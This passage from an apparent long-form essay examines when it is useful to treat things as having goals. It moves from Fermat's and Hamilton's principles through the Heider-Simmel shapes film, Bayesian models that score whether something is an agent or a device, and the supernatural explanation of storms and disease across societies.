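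Fermat knew about such mirrors. In his letter of 1664, he replied that we should treat light reflecting from a point on a curve as if it reflected from the flat surface that touches the curve at that point. The actual path is always the shortest of the paths by way of that flat surface. The geometry is correct, but in a hollow mirror the flat surface lies behind the glass, so light could not take most of the routes being compared. As when we interpreted the lectern as having come to believe that the corridor was the centre of the world, Fermat continues to attribute an aim to light by changing what that aim is about.

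Physicists now say that the time along the actual path must be stationary, which means that a small change in the path makes no difference to the time, to a first approximation. The time can be stationary at a maximum as well as at a minimum, so the principle covers both the pool and the mirror. Stationary time is enough because waves on neighbouring paths reinforce one another when their travel times are nearly equal, whether or not those times are the shortest.

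Light can take many equally quick paths through a lens to the focus. A magnifying glass is thicker in the middle, which delays light on the shorter central paths just enough for light from every part of the lens to arrive together. Clerselier worried that nature would not know which of two paths to prefer, but in a lens light takes all of the tied paths.

Even the revised principle fails when light goes through a very narrow slit. The light spreads out instead of carrying straight on and leaving a thin bright line on a screen behind the slit. With green light, a slit a tenth of a millimetre wide and a screen two metres away, the central bright band is about 2 centimetres across. If you make the slit ten times narrower, the band becomes ten times wider. An agent looking for the quickest way through a gap would have no reason to behave this way.

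The wave account predicts the width of the band of light that a slit produces. Light heading off to one side normally cancels, because for each contribution there is another half a wave behind it. A narrow slit blocks most of the light that would cancel the rest. The first dark line appears at the angle where the light from one half of the slit cancels the light from the other half. The sine of that angle is the wavelength divided by the width of the slit, so a narrower slit gives a larger angle. The wave account also explains why Fermat's principle is safe to use when the openings and obstacles are much larger than a wavelength.

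### Least action and the Supreme Being

Stones and planets obey a principle much like Fermat's. The French scientist Pierre Louis Maupertuis proposed the first version in 1744, and physicists now use a later one by the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton. It concerns a quantity called action. To find it, take a body's kinetic energy *K* (the energy of its motion) at each moment, subtract its potential energy *V* (which for a stone increases with height), and add up the results over the whole journey:

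*S* = ∫(*K* − *V*) d*t*.

Under the principle of least action, a body going from one place to another in a given time follows the path on which the action *S* is stationary.

Suppose you throw a one-kilogram ball straight up and catch it at the same height one second later. If the ball hovered in place for that second, its action would be zero. If it rises 1.2 metres and falls back in the usual way, its action is about −4 joule-seconds. If it went twice as high in the same time, its action would be zero again. Going higher lowers the action, but the ball must then move faster to return in time, which raises the action. The action is lowest when the ball rises 1.2 metres, which is how high it really goes. For a stone thrown sideways from a cliff, the same calculation gives a parabola, which we could not predict by supposing only that the stone wants to reach the ground.

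Maupertuis thought this was evidence of a wise creator. Glick reports that he called it "a principle so wise, so worthy of the Supreme Being". His formula differed from Hamilton's, but the modern one does not support his reading. It requires only that the action be stationary, which does not always mean that anything is minimised. Believing in this creator, unlike believing in a god who sends storms in anger, also gives us no reason to expect anything that the equation does not already predict. The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who put the principle at the centre of mechanics, regarded it as a result of the ordinary laws of motion and not as a metaphysical principle. In a wide range of cases it is equivalent to Newton's laws, which predict a body's motion from each moment to the next without reference to where the body will end up.

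Philosophers disagree about what the principle means. Yemima Ben-Menahem, in the book *Causation in Science* (2018), argues that quantum theory finally removes the appearance of purpose. The argument, as Glick reconstructs it, relies on a method of Feynman's that resembles the wave account of light. To find the probability that a particle goes from one place to another, one adds up a contribution from every possible path. Each contribution has a phase, like the position of a wave in its cycle, equal to the path's action divided by a constant, ħ, of about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The ball's action, about 4 joule-seconds in size, is more than 10³⁴ times larger than ħ. Even a tiny change of path therefore shifts the phase through many cycles, and the contributions cancel except very near the path of stationary action. For an electron in an atom, the action is not so large compared with ħ, so many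 paths contribute and no single one stands out.

Glick doubts that this settles the matter. The derivation is exact only if ħ is zero, which it isn't. If two theories agree about balls, we can't infer from that alone which one explains the other. And even if least action does follow from quantum theory, it might still describe a real dependence in nature, as many non-fundamental principles do. Glick also questions whether Feynman's method describes a mechanism at all. The paths it adds up run through an abstract space of possible arrangements, not ordinary space, and Feynman seems to have treated them as a way to calculate.

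Glick himself proposes that least action explains in the same way as the conservation of energy, as a constraint on what can happen. The conservation of energy rules out certain motions whatever the forces involved, and nobody supposes that a pendulum aims to conserve energy. Least action is similarly general. It survived when Einstein's theory of relativity replaced Newton's laws, and this so impressed the physicist Max Planck that he ranked it highest among physical laws. Glick does not completely rule out interpreting least action in terms of purpose, but finds it a poor fit. A purpose is normally a later state that is good for the thing that has it, whereas stationary action is a feature of the whole path, and we specify the end point when we set the problem.

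Ben-Menahem and Glick would both expect the ball to rise 1.2 metres. They disagree about what explains the forecast, but neither explanation requires anything that chooses. Even if Glick is right that Feynman's sum describes no mechanism, that isn't evidence for purpose. It only removes the most vivid illustration of the case against it.

### Comparing light with the lifeguard

The lifeguard also takes the quickest path, but we can change what the lifeguard does by changing what the lifeguard believes. If there is a strong current that nobody can see from the beach, the lifeguard will take the route that would have been quickest in still water, and we can predict this mistake only if we know about the false belief. If someone replaces the water in the pool with syrup, which slows light more, light takes the quickest path through the syrup from the start, so there is no mistake for a false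 belief to explain.

The lifeguard's goal can also change. If the swimmer stands up in shallow water and waves, the lifeguard will slow to a walk or turn back. If you take the coin out of the pool, the light that was falling on it still follows the same path and lands on the bottom. The lamp was shining in every direction, and the coin was a destination only because we had asked how light gets there. Treating light as if it "chooses" the quickest path is a correct and often convenient way to calculate where it goes, provided that we look for stationary travel times and the light doesn't pass through narrow slits.

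## Moving shapes and the probability that they have goals

Physicists can compare claims about what light or a stone wants with equations that predict its path exactly. We have no such equations for most moving things, and we decide whether to treat them as agents by watching how they move. Very little movement is enough to persuade people that something is an agent. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a film of two triangles and a disc and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, nearly always as people.

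### A film of two triangles and a disc

The film lasts about two and a half minutes and shows only a large triangle, a small triangle, a disc, and a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel, psychologists at Smith College, cut the shapes out of cardboard and laid them on a lit glass plate above a mirror, which reflected the image into a camera. They moved the shapes a short distance after each exposure.

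In Heider and Simmel's film, a large triangle goes into a rectangle and shuts the door. When a small triangle and a disc arrive, the large triangle comes out and hits the small one until it stops moving, while the disc slips inside. The large triangle goes in after the disc and drives it from corner to corner. The small triangle then opens the door, the disc gets out, and the two of them shut the large triangle in. It eventually gets out, chases them twice round the rectangle and, after they have gone, breaks the walls. Heider and Simmel describe the film in similar words because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated and hard to understand.

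Only one student described the shapes almost entirely in geometric terms, and even that student called the large triangle "he" near the end. Two others saw the shapes as birds. Nineteen of the 34 students wrote a connected story, typically about a man who fights a rival over a woman.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to interpret the movements as the actions of people, and asked them ten questions. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. Half of them thought two men were fighting over a woman, but one thought the large triangle was a mother punishing her children for coming home late. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, a prisoner escapes from his executioner,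 and in another, a husband and wife quarrel over their child.

Heider and Simmel used the reversed film to work out what the interpretations depended on. If one triangle moves up to the other and stops, and the other then moves off in the same direction, viewers see the first triangle hit the second. When the film runs backwards, they see the second hit the first. But when a triangle and the door move together, viewers see the triangle moving the door in both versions. Heider and Simmel attribute this to the triangle moving by itself elsewhere in the film, which the door never does.

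A shape that follows another may be chasing it or being led by it. When the film is played forwards, the large triangle wins a fight and then follows the other two shapes, and nearly every viewer said it was chasing them. When the film is reversed, the large triangle moves in front. Four viewers said the other two were chasing it, and five said it was leading them, for example to show them a house it wanted to rent out. Viewers who saw a chase mostly took the large triangle for a timid or cautious person, while those who saw it leading mostly took it for a bully or someone with initiative.

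The psychologists Heider and Simmel made their shapes move like agents. Their own list of scenes includes a fight and a chase, so viewers who saw these were arguably just following the film. This makes the film a poor test of whether people see agents where there are none. Heider and Simmel did not intend it as one, since they wanted to know what produced the interpretations, not whether they were correct. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, which repeated the study 75 years later with 32 new films and 66 participants, is open to the same objection because its films were also designed to depict social plots.

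The students also explained only what they had already seen. If someone had stopped the film halfway and asked what would happen next, talk of bullies and frightened discs might have worked quite well, but only because people who animate such a story are likely to continue it in the usual way. It would not have worked if someone had changed the scene. At one point the large triangle seems to be trying to open the door from inside. If someone painted a wide gap in the opposite wall on every frame, a person trying to get out would leave through the gap, but the triangle would make the same movements at the door, because they are already on the film.

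### Working backwards from a path to a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this kind of interpretation into a calculation. Like Dennett, they assume that an agent will take a more or less efficient way to its goal. If we know the goal and the layout of the room, we can then work out how probable each path is. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, lets us work backwards from the path to the goal:

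P(goal | path, room) ∝ P(path | goal, room) × P(goal | room).

Here P(goal | path, room) is the probability of a goal given the path and the room, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the probability of the goal before anything moved.

Participants watched a dot move across a grid of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three marked goals, A, B and C. In the model, a straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step has length √2, and the dot usually but not always takes the step that puts it on the shortest route to its goal. In some trials a solid wall was in the way, and in others the wall had a gap. When the shortest route to B went through the gap and the dot went round the wall instead, participants thought it less likely to be heading for B. They did not draw this conclusion from the same detour when the wall was solid. The model gives the same results.

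Baker and colleagues correlated the predictions of several versions of the model with 16 participants' ratings of 99 animations, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect fit. A version in which the dot has one fixed goal scored 0.82, and one in which it may occasionally change its goal scored 0.97. A simpler rule, which uses only the dot's latest step and takes its goal to be whatever it has just moved towards, scored 0.96, so reasoning about efficient paths added little in most trials. The rule did worse in a few trials where the latest steps fitted A and B equally well but the dot had earlier not taken a short cut to B. In those trials, participants thought A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the rule made them about equally likely.

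The difference was larger when participants had to predict what would happen next. Another 23 people watched a dot make up to four trips to the same place, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If it had repeatedly detoured through a particular square, they expected it to do so again. A version of the model in which the dot can have a stop along the way scored 0.96. The version with one fixed goal scored −0.03, because it always predicts the direct route, and an extended version of the latest-step rule scored 0.54.

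These scores measure how well the model predicts people's judgements. They don't measure how well the model or the people predict the dot, because the dot never made the final trip. The same method can also make forecasts about interventions. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) uses an earlier model to predict what an agent will do when the constraints on it change. Infants between six and twelve months old seem to make such forecasts too. In experiments the paper cites, infants who had seen a shape take an efficient route to a goal expected it to take the most efficient route after its surroundings changed.

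The experimenters had also told participants that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the participants assumed the dot was an agent and that the models were built on the same assumption, whereas in real life people often have to work out whether something is an agent. They suggest comparing how well intentional and non-intentional models explain a thing's movements, as Orseau and colleagues later did.

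### The probability of a path for a device and for an agent

Orseau and colleagues use a yellow triangle that moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time, in a walled grid with four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). They compare two descriptions of its path. In one, the triangle is a device that responds to each situation according to a table, and in the other it is an agent that tries to reach one of the balloons. Both descriptions allow it to depart occasionally from its usual behaviour.

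A situation, for the device, consists of what is in the square ahead (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of the four colours) and the direction of the last move. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 situations. A table with one of four moves for each could take 4²⁴ forms, or about 280 trillion. As nobody knows in advance which table the device follows, the calculation averages over all of them, including tables that give only the probability of each move. The average works out very simply. Let *n* be the number of times the triangle has already been in its present situation, and *nᵢ* the number of those times it made move *i*. The probability that it will make move *i* now is

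(*nᵢ* + 1)/(*n* + 4).

In a new situation each move therefore has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has responded the same way once, the probability that it will do so again is 2/5, and after six times it is 7/10. Multiplying these probabilities for all the steps gives *D*, the probability of the whole path if the triangle is a device.

For an agent, we choose a balloon *u* and work out which moves are best at each step, meaning that they lie on a shortest route to that balloon. Let *b* be the number of best moves at a given step, which may be more than one. The agent makes an error with probability ε. Each best move therefore has a probability of (1 − ε)/*b*, and each of the others has a probability of ε/(4 − *b*). We don't know ε either, so we average over every value from 0 to 1. If the path has *T* steps and the triangle made a best move at *m* of them, its probability is

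*G*(*u*) = *Q*/((*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *m*)).

C(*T*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* steps out of *T*. *Q* is the product of 1/*b* for every step with a best move and 1/(4 − *b*) for every step with an error. *G*, the probability of the path if the triangle is an agent, is the average of *G*(*u*) over the four balloons.

The term C(*T*, *m*) penalizes errors. For a path of 20 steps with no errors, it is 1, so we divide *Q* by 21. With one error we divide by 420, and with ten errors by nearly 3.9 million.

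Orseau and colleagues assume that, before it moves, the triangle is equally likely to be an agent or a device. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is an agent after we have seen the path is

P(agent | path) = *G*/(*G* + *D*),

and the odds for agency are *G* to *D*.

Each of these probabilities is equivalent to a series of forecasts, one for each move, based only on the moves before it. Fitting a goal to the path afterwards therefore does not raise the probability.

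### Results for six paths

*D* and *G* are tiny for any long path, so Orseau and colleagues report their negative log likelihoods, −ln *D* and −ln *G*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The better description has the lower number. If the two numbers differ by *d*, the odds are e^*d* to 1 in its favor, where e is about 2.718, so each 2.3 added to *d* multiplies the odds by about ten.

| Path | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
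|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 300 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 100 billion to 1 for a device |
| Changing goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

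For the straight path, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940. The probability that the triangle is an agent therefore rises from 50 per cent to about 99.9 per cent.

When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, it keeps returning to the same places, so roughly half its moves take it away from any given balloon and count as errors. The device description soon gives the moves high probabilities, because the same few situations always lead to the same moves. For the smallest possible loop, which has four moves, the formula gives 18.1, close to the value in the table. When the triangle follows walls, a table that makes it turn whenever there is a wall in front also accounts for its path much better than the goal of reaching a balloon does, though we might be tempted to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

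An agent need not be very efficient. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the balloon is so hard to reach that a device would be even less likely to get there. In the path with changing goals, the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns towards the green one before arriving. For this path, Orseau and colleagues let the agent's goal change, as Baker and colleagues had done, with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*.

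The method compares only the device and agent descriptions, so it can give a high probability to one that fits poorly, as the random path shows. Orseau and colleagues had the triangle choose each of 100 moves at random, and the calculation gives a 92 per cent probability that it is a device. But a third description, which gives each move a probability of 1/4, scores 100 × ln 4 = 138.63, which is better than either. The path is about 20 times as probable under this description as under the device description, and about 240 times as probable as under the agent description.

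The experimenter can make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so a triangle with odds of 940 to 1 for agency may be no more of an agent than the ones in the film. To find out, we could move the magenta balloon when the triangle is halfway to it. An agent would turn towards the balloon's new position, while a triangle following a script would carry on to the old one. The same formula could score this test, because a triangle that carried on would start to make moves that the formula counts as errors. Orseau and colleagues did not try this, so their odds only compare two descriptions of an undisturbed path.

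### Choosing which goals and devices to allow

The results also depend on which agents we allow. If agents can't change goals, the agent description's score for the fifth path worsens from 30.30 to 92.14. The device description still scores 64.49, so the odds change from 700 trillion to 1 for agency to about a trillion to 1 against it, even though the triangle's moves are the same.

Allowing goals to change seems reasonable, since people change their minds. But suppose we add a fifth goal, which is to go round and round in exactly the loop that the circling triangle follows. Each step now has one best move, and the triangle always makes it. *G* is then at least 1/5 × 1/26, for a score of at most 4.87 against the device's 18.01, and the odds become about 500,000 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. As with the lectern and its supposed goal of staying where it is, we have chosen the goal to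 match what the object already does.

We could reply that such a contrived goal should get less weight than reaching a balloon. To bring the odds back to even, we would have to give it a weight of about one in 2.5 million instead of one in five. We can't tell from the triangle's path whether that weight is right. But we can choose the goals and their weights before we see the path, as a person who saw only a room with four balloons might. The odds would then measure how well that person's assumptions had predicted the path.

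McGregor and colleagues direct their theorem about lecterns and other trivial agents at this method in particular. In the proof, given in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), they imagine a world where any departure from the system's actual behaviour is fatal. Until it departs, the system has a 3/4 chance of success at every step. If it never departs, it is certain to succeed eventually, but if it first departs at step *k*, it has a (1/4)^*k* chance of never succeeding. Even a triangle that goes round in circles is perfectly rational in some such world, so they doubt that behaviour alone could ever separate agents from non-agents.

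This proof works only for systems that never act at random, but random behaviour can be rational if the agent has a poor memory. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who must take the second exit on a road with endless identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed any. If he always turns, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never turns, he drives on for ever. If he turns with probability *p* at each exit, his chance of leaving at the second is (1 − *p*)*p*, which is highest when *p* is 1/2. An observer who assumed the driver could remember the exits would count many of his moves as errors.

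Orseau and colleagues discuss a more general way of choosing the weights, called a universal prior. It covers every device and every goal that a computer program can specify, which means nobody has to list them by hand. Each one gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight.

Unfortunately, it also blurs the contrast between agents and devices. Any agent can be rewritten as a device by combining its goal with a single program that works out the best move for any goal. If that program is *K* bits long, the device description needs at most *K* bits more than the agent description, however long the path, so the odds for agency cannot exceed 2^*K* to 1. With a 10-bit program, the limit would be about 1,000 to 1. A real planning program would be much longer and the limit much higher, but the limit would depend on the programming language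 and not on the triangle.

One remedy is to use a speed prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. Planning takes time, so a device that has to plan gets a lower prior probability. But if the agent description isn't penalised for planning too, too many things will look like agents. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating for this by reducing the weight of each goal, for example from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. They describe the resulting probability of agency as subjective because it depends on the observer's knowledge and biases.

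### Treating the states of a machine as beliefs

The calculation uses only what the triangle does. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead assume that we know how a system works inside, and ask whether we can consistently treat its internal states as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone chooses actions without seeing the full state of the world, and receives rewards that depend on the state and the actions.

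To interpret a machine in this way, we attribute a goal to it and assign each of its internal states a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden states of some imagined world. The interpretation is consistent if every input moves the machine into a state whose belief is the one Bayes' rule requires, and if its output is always the best action given that belief and goal.

In one of their examples, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden world is in condition 1 and not condition 2. Suppose the number is 0.5. Given what the machine is doing, the imagined world will next be in condition 1 with probability 0.45. A certain signal then arrives with probability 0.9 in condition 1 and 0.4 in condition 2. If the signal arrives, the probability of condition 1 should become

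(0.9 × 0.45)/(0.9 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55) = 0.648,

and the machine does in fact move from 0.5 to 0.648. If the other possible signal arrives, the probability should fall to 0.12, and the machine moves to 0.12.

Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so a machine that is wrong about everything can still meet their requirement. The arithmetic would be the same if condition 1 were a leaking pipe or a feverish patient. A machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation under which it influences the world. According to McGregor and colleagues, earlier work by Virgo, Biehl and McGregor showed that a system can fairly easily have a consistent interpretation in terms of beliefs alone, and that such interpretations are never unique.

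McGregor and colleagues also show how closely beliefs and goals depend on each other. Imagine an agent that needs to succeed only once and cannot tell whether it has. There is a 90 per cent chance that it has already succeeded and is now in a place where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it has not succeeded and is in a place where only action B would work. It should choose B, because its choice matters only if it hasn't yet succeeded. Someone watching might conclude that the agent was sure it was in the second place, even though the first was nine times as likely.

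So consistency is a different requirement from predictive success. To check it, we must know the machine's mechanism, and if we know that, we can already predict its outputs without mentioning beliefs. The approach is more relevant to realism about beliefs, because it gives a condition for a belief to correspond to something inside the system. But if several interpretations are consistent, passing the test does not show that any one of them gives the system's actual beliefs. The test is also too strict for people and animals, because Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian reasoning and do not cover approximations.

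### Agency as compression

Dividing a negative log likelihood by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives the number of bits an ideal code would need to record the path. The straight path to the magenta balloon takes about 26 bits if we treat the triangle as a device and 16 if we treat it as an agent. Assuming a goal saves about 10 bits because it predicts the path better.

Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, applies this idea to whole sciences. He argues that researchers attribute features such as memory or strategic reasoning to a system because doing so makes their models shorter or more accurate, and that researchers in different sciences need different features because they want to predict different things. All six fields he compares need goals in their models, but only four need more than a minimal memory, and only cognitive scientists treat the ability to understand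 other minds as essential.

One of his examples is slime mould, a single-celled organism without a brain. Placed in a maze with food, it sends tubes down every passage, then gradually withdraws from the unsuccessful ones until it connects the food by the shortest route. If researchers cut that route, it soon finds the next best. Control theorists would describe each piece of tube as correcting an error, as a thermostat does. In the equation Hallgren gives for them,

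d*ρᵢ*/d*t* = α(*ρᵢ** − *ρᵢ*) + β∑(*ρⱼ* − *ρᵢ*),

*ρᵢ* is the density of living material in piece *i*, d*ρᵢ*/d*t* is how fast that density changes, and *ρᵢ** is the level to which it tends to return. The sum covers every neighbouring piece *j*. The constants α and β set how strongly the piece responds to its own error and to its neighbours.

Developmental biologists, by contrast, would say the mould pursues a goal through many cooperating parts and expect it to adapt to new situations in ways that simple feedback does not. Cognitive scientists would deny that it is an agent and predict that nothing it does in one maze will help it in another. Hallgren concludes that none of these approaches is simply wrong, because each predicts something the others miss.

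Hallgren says that different predictions hold in different contexts, but that seems too generous where the models disagree about the same experiment. If the mould consistently did better in a second maze because of what had happened in the first, the control theorists' equation would need some form of memory and the cognitive scientists' prediction would be false. Orseau and colleagues score their two descriptions against each other, but Hallgren does not do this for the predictions he discusses. Until someone does, we can explain why scientists might choose different models by calling the models compression, but we can't tell which one compresses the mould's behaviour best.

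Hallgren's other biological example is a colony of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic. Some of the bacteria share genes for resistance with their neighbours, and others lie dormant until the danger has passed, which looks like military planning. Evolutionary biologists can account for it without any planning, using the equation

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*),

where *xᵢ* is the share of the population that behaves in way *i*, *fᵢ* is how well those bacteria reproduce, and *f̄* is the average for the whole population. Any behaviour that does better than average becomes more common. The two descriptions differ about what would happen if we could deceive the colony. An army that heard a false rumour of a new weapon might change its plans, but bacteria respond to chemical signals and selection, so a rumour would make no difference to them.

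## Gods who send storms, disease and famine

Many people have believed that the weather responds to what they do. In Leviticus 26:3–4, in the Hebrew Bible, God promises the Israelites that if they follow his laws, he will send rain in its season, and the land and the trees will bear their crops. Later in the chapter, he warns that if they disobey, he will make the sky like iron and the earth like bronze.

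A farmer who believes this can use Dennett's four steps to forecast his harvest. He treats God as a rational agent, and supposes that God knows what the Israelites have been doing and wants them to obey. Such an agent would reward obedience with rain if he controlled the weather, so the farmer expects a good harvest in a year when the people have obeyed. The farmer also has to assume that God can make it rain, whereas the forecast about Jay needed no such assumption because everyone knows that Jay can stay away from a party.

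A model of an all-knowing god is less flexible in one way than a model of a person, because false beliefs can't explain what the god does. If drought follows a year of obedience, a farmer can't suppose that God failed to notice, so he has to revise his view of what God wants or decide that the people did not really obey.

The alternative is to forecast from the farmer's memory of how often the rains have failed, which gives the same forecast whatever people do. The two forecasts differ whenever people change their conduct, so someone could test which is more accurate. Rain would be better evidence than crops, because obedience might improve harvests without a god's help. In the previous chapter of Leviticus, God orders farmers to leave their land unsown every seventh year, and resting the soil may improve later harvests whether or not a god rewards it, but it won't bring rain.

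### Supernatural explanations in 114 societies

Joshua Conrad Jackson, Danica Wilbanks and colleagues studied which events people explain by gods, spirits and the like. For a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, they searched ethnographies, which are descriptions of how a people lives, usually written by an anthropologist. In their Behavioral Scientist article *God of the Gaps*, they say the texts date from the eighteenth to the twentieth century and cover 114 nonindustrial societies, from the hunter-gatherer !Kung to the Javanese, who had cities. They counted an explanation as supernatural if it involved an agent such as a god or a witch, or a force such as karma or the evil eye, according to Scimex's *We're more likely to invoke the supernatural to explain natural events*.

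*Supernatural Explanations Across the Globe Are More Common for Natural Than Social*, an earlier draft by Jackson, Wilbanks and colleagues that covers 109 societies, describes the coding in more detail. Research assistants read the relevant passages and classed supernatural explanations of each kind of event as absent, uncommon or common. An explanation was "uncommon" if only individuals or small groups held it. The assistants recorded "absent" only if the ethnographer had described such an event, so a society with no recorded floods was not counted as lacking a supernatural explanation for them. The researchers chose six kinds of harmful event because earlier research had found that people give supernatural explanations for harm more often than for good fortune.

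The published paper found supernatural explanations in these shares of the societies:

| Event | Share of societies |
|---|---|
| Disease | 96% |
| Food scarcity | 92% |
| Natural hazards | 90% |
| Murder | 82% |
| War | 67% |
| Theft | 26% |

Only one society, the Burusho of northern Pakistan, had no supernatural explanation for any of the six. In *Ghosts and gaps*, Young (2023) reports that the researchers attributed this to thin records and warned that many of the texts reflect the outlook of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Western writers.

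Jackson and his colleagues conclude that people turn to supernatural agents when no human being is clearly responsible. Theft fits this well, but the figure for murder is nearly as high as the one for natural hazards, even though murders are committed by people. The researchers suggest that in large societies the culprit often stays unknown. An example in the draft points to another reason. Among the Papago of the American Southwest, people blamed many fatal illnesses on witchcraft, and they could charge a healer whose treatment had failed with murder by sorcery. The assistants coded this as a supernatural explanation of murder, whereas a doctor would have recorded at least some of those deaths under disease. The explanation that the researchers set out to measure can therefore affect whether a death counts as a natural or a social event.

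Some supernatural explanations also don't involve an agent with a goal. The Kapauku of Indonesia attributed earthquakes to the thumping tail of a mythical beast, but a tail that thumps for no reason doesn't help anyone predict the next earthquake. The Thonga of southern Africa kept a medicine that they believed would ferment out through a hole in its container when war was near, a forecast that didn't depend on what anyone wanted. The Aweikoma of Brazil did use something like the intentional stance. They believed that some spirits made people ill because the spirits wanted company, and lured them with talk of a country full of game and honey. The percentages combine all these kinds of belief, so they overstate how many societies explained such events by what an agent wanted. They also don't measure how often people used an explanation to make a forecast, or whether the forecast came true.

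### Hume's unknown causes and Horton's hidden ones

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a simple account of such beliefs in 1757, in a passage that opens *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010). Hume wrote that people are in "absolute ignorance of causes" and anxious about their future. They keep thinking about the unknown causes on which their fortunes depend, and they imagine these causes as having thought, reason and passion like their own. If Hume is right, people imagine a mind behind the storm because minds are what they know best, and that is no reason to expect the belief to help them forecast storms.

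In essays of the 1960s, Robin Horton, a British anthropologist who spent most of his career in Nigeria, compared gods and spirits to the theoretical entities of science, such as atoms. Physicists explain many different visible events by a few kinds of things that nobody can see, and Horton thought that followers of African traditional religions used spirits in the same way. A diviner who blames an illness on an angry ancestor is normally expected to say what made the ancestor angry, for example a quarrel in the family. The explanation then links two visible events, the quarrel and the illness, which common sense would not have connected.

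Horton also argued that these hidden causes resemble people because people seem predictable. He thought we model what we don't understand on whatever around us seems most orderly. In a small, settled community that is other people, whose habits and duties everyone knows, while in an industrial city it is more likely to be machines.

The comparison with atoms sets a high standard, however. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Jean Perrin estimated the number of molecules in a given amount of substance by several unrelated methods, and the answers agreed. To meet that standard, the diviner would have to hear of the quarrel first and then predict who would fall ill. Horton acknowledged that when a forecast based on spirits failed, people usually excused the failure and kept the theory.

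### Do people detect too many agents?

In 1993 the American anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that religion grows out of our habit of seeing human forms where there are none, such as faces in clouds. The psychologist Justin Barrett then proposed that people have a "hyperactive agency detection device", a mental mechanism that evolved to detect agents from the slightest sign.

Barrett's reason is that missing a real agent is much worse than imagining one. If you hear a rustle in the grass and run from what was only the wind, you lose a little energy, but if you ignore a leopard, you may die. If the second mistake is a thousand times as bad as the first, you should run even when the chance of a leopard is only about one in a thousand. On this theory, ancestors who saw too many agents survived, and their descendants came to believe in invisible ones.

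The arithmetic is correct, but it only gives you a reason to run, which you can do while still thinking there is almost certainly no leopard. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, add that someone running away doesn't need to consider what the leopard thinks or wants, whereas religious people care a great deal about what their gods think and want. Many gods also have no body that anyone could mistake for a branch.

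Willard and Russell-Wilks find no good evidence, after almost 30 years, that people over-detect agents. In one experiment they cite, people who got ambiguous signs were more likely to assume that no agent was there. In another, from 2024, participants listened for voices in noise. Those led to expect many voices heard some that were not there, and those who expected few missed some that were, but participants had no general bias towards hearing voices. People do see faces in clouds and on toast, but they correct the mistake within about a quarter of a second. Defenders of the theory often cite Heider and Simmel's film, but its makers designed the shapes to move like agents.

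A defender could reply that an occasional mistake is enough, if people sometimes build on it. Barrett himself accepts that we don't invent a spirit every time the leaves rustle. But the defender would then need to explain why people dismiss most false alarms and turn a few into gods.

Willard and Russell-Wilks answer that people want an explanation. When something matters to them and they know of no simpler cause, they explain it by someone's thoughts and feelings, because social explanations come easily. If a storm is a sign of anger, they may also be able to do something about it, such as finding out what pleases whoever is angry. Explaining events this way takes effort and practice, unlike the instant reaction Barrett described.

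The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied the Azande of central Africa, who blamed witchcraft when a granary collapsed on some people. He pointed out that termites had eaten the supports, but the Azande already knew that. They used witchcraft to explain why the granary fell at that moment and on those people. Termite damage is much more useful for prediction, because anyone who inspects the supports can tell that a granary is likely to fall, whereas the Azande blamed witchcraft only after it had fallen.

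The survey of 114 societies doesn't show which theory is right, since people would come to believe that spirits cause disease and storms whether they detect too many agents or want explanations. The experiments support Willard and Russell-Wilks, but wanting explanations does not guarantee finding useful ones. In *The Agential View of Misfortune*, Planer and Sterelny (2024) argue that the habit of blaming death and bad luck on other people's hidden malice is mistaken and seems to harm individuals and groups far more than it could benefit them.

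### Gadgets with minds of their own

Waytz and colleagues tested whether people attribute more of a mind to things they can't predict. They gave 32 people descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that owners could program it either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read only that it would do one or the other. Everyone read descriptions that made half the gadgets seem predictable and half unpredictable, and the gadgets described as predictable to one group were described as unpredictable to the other.

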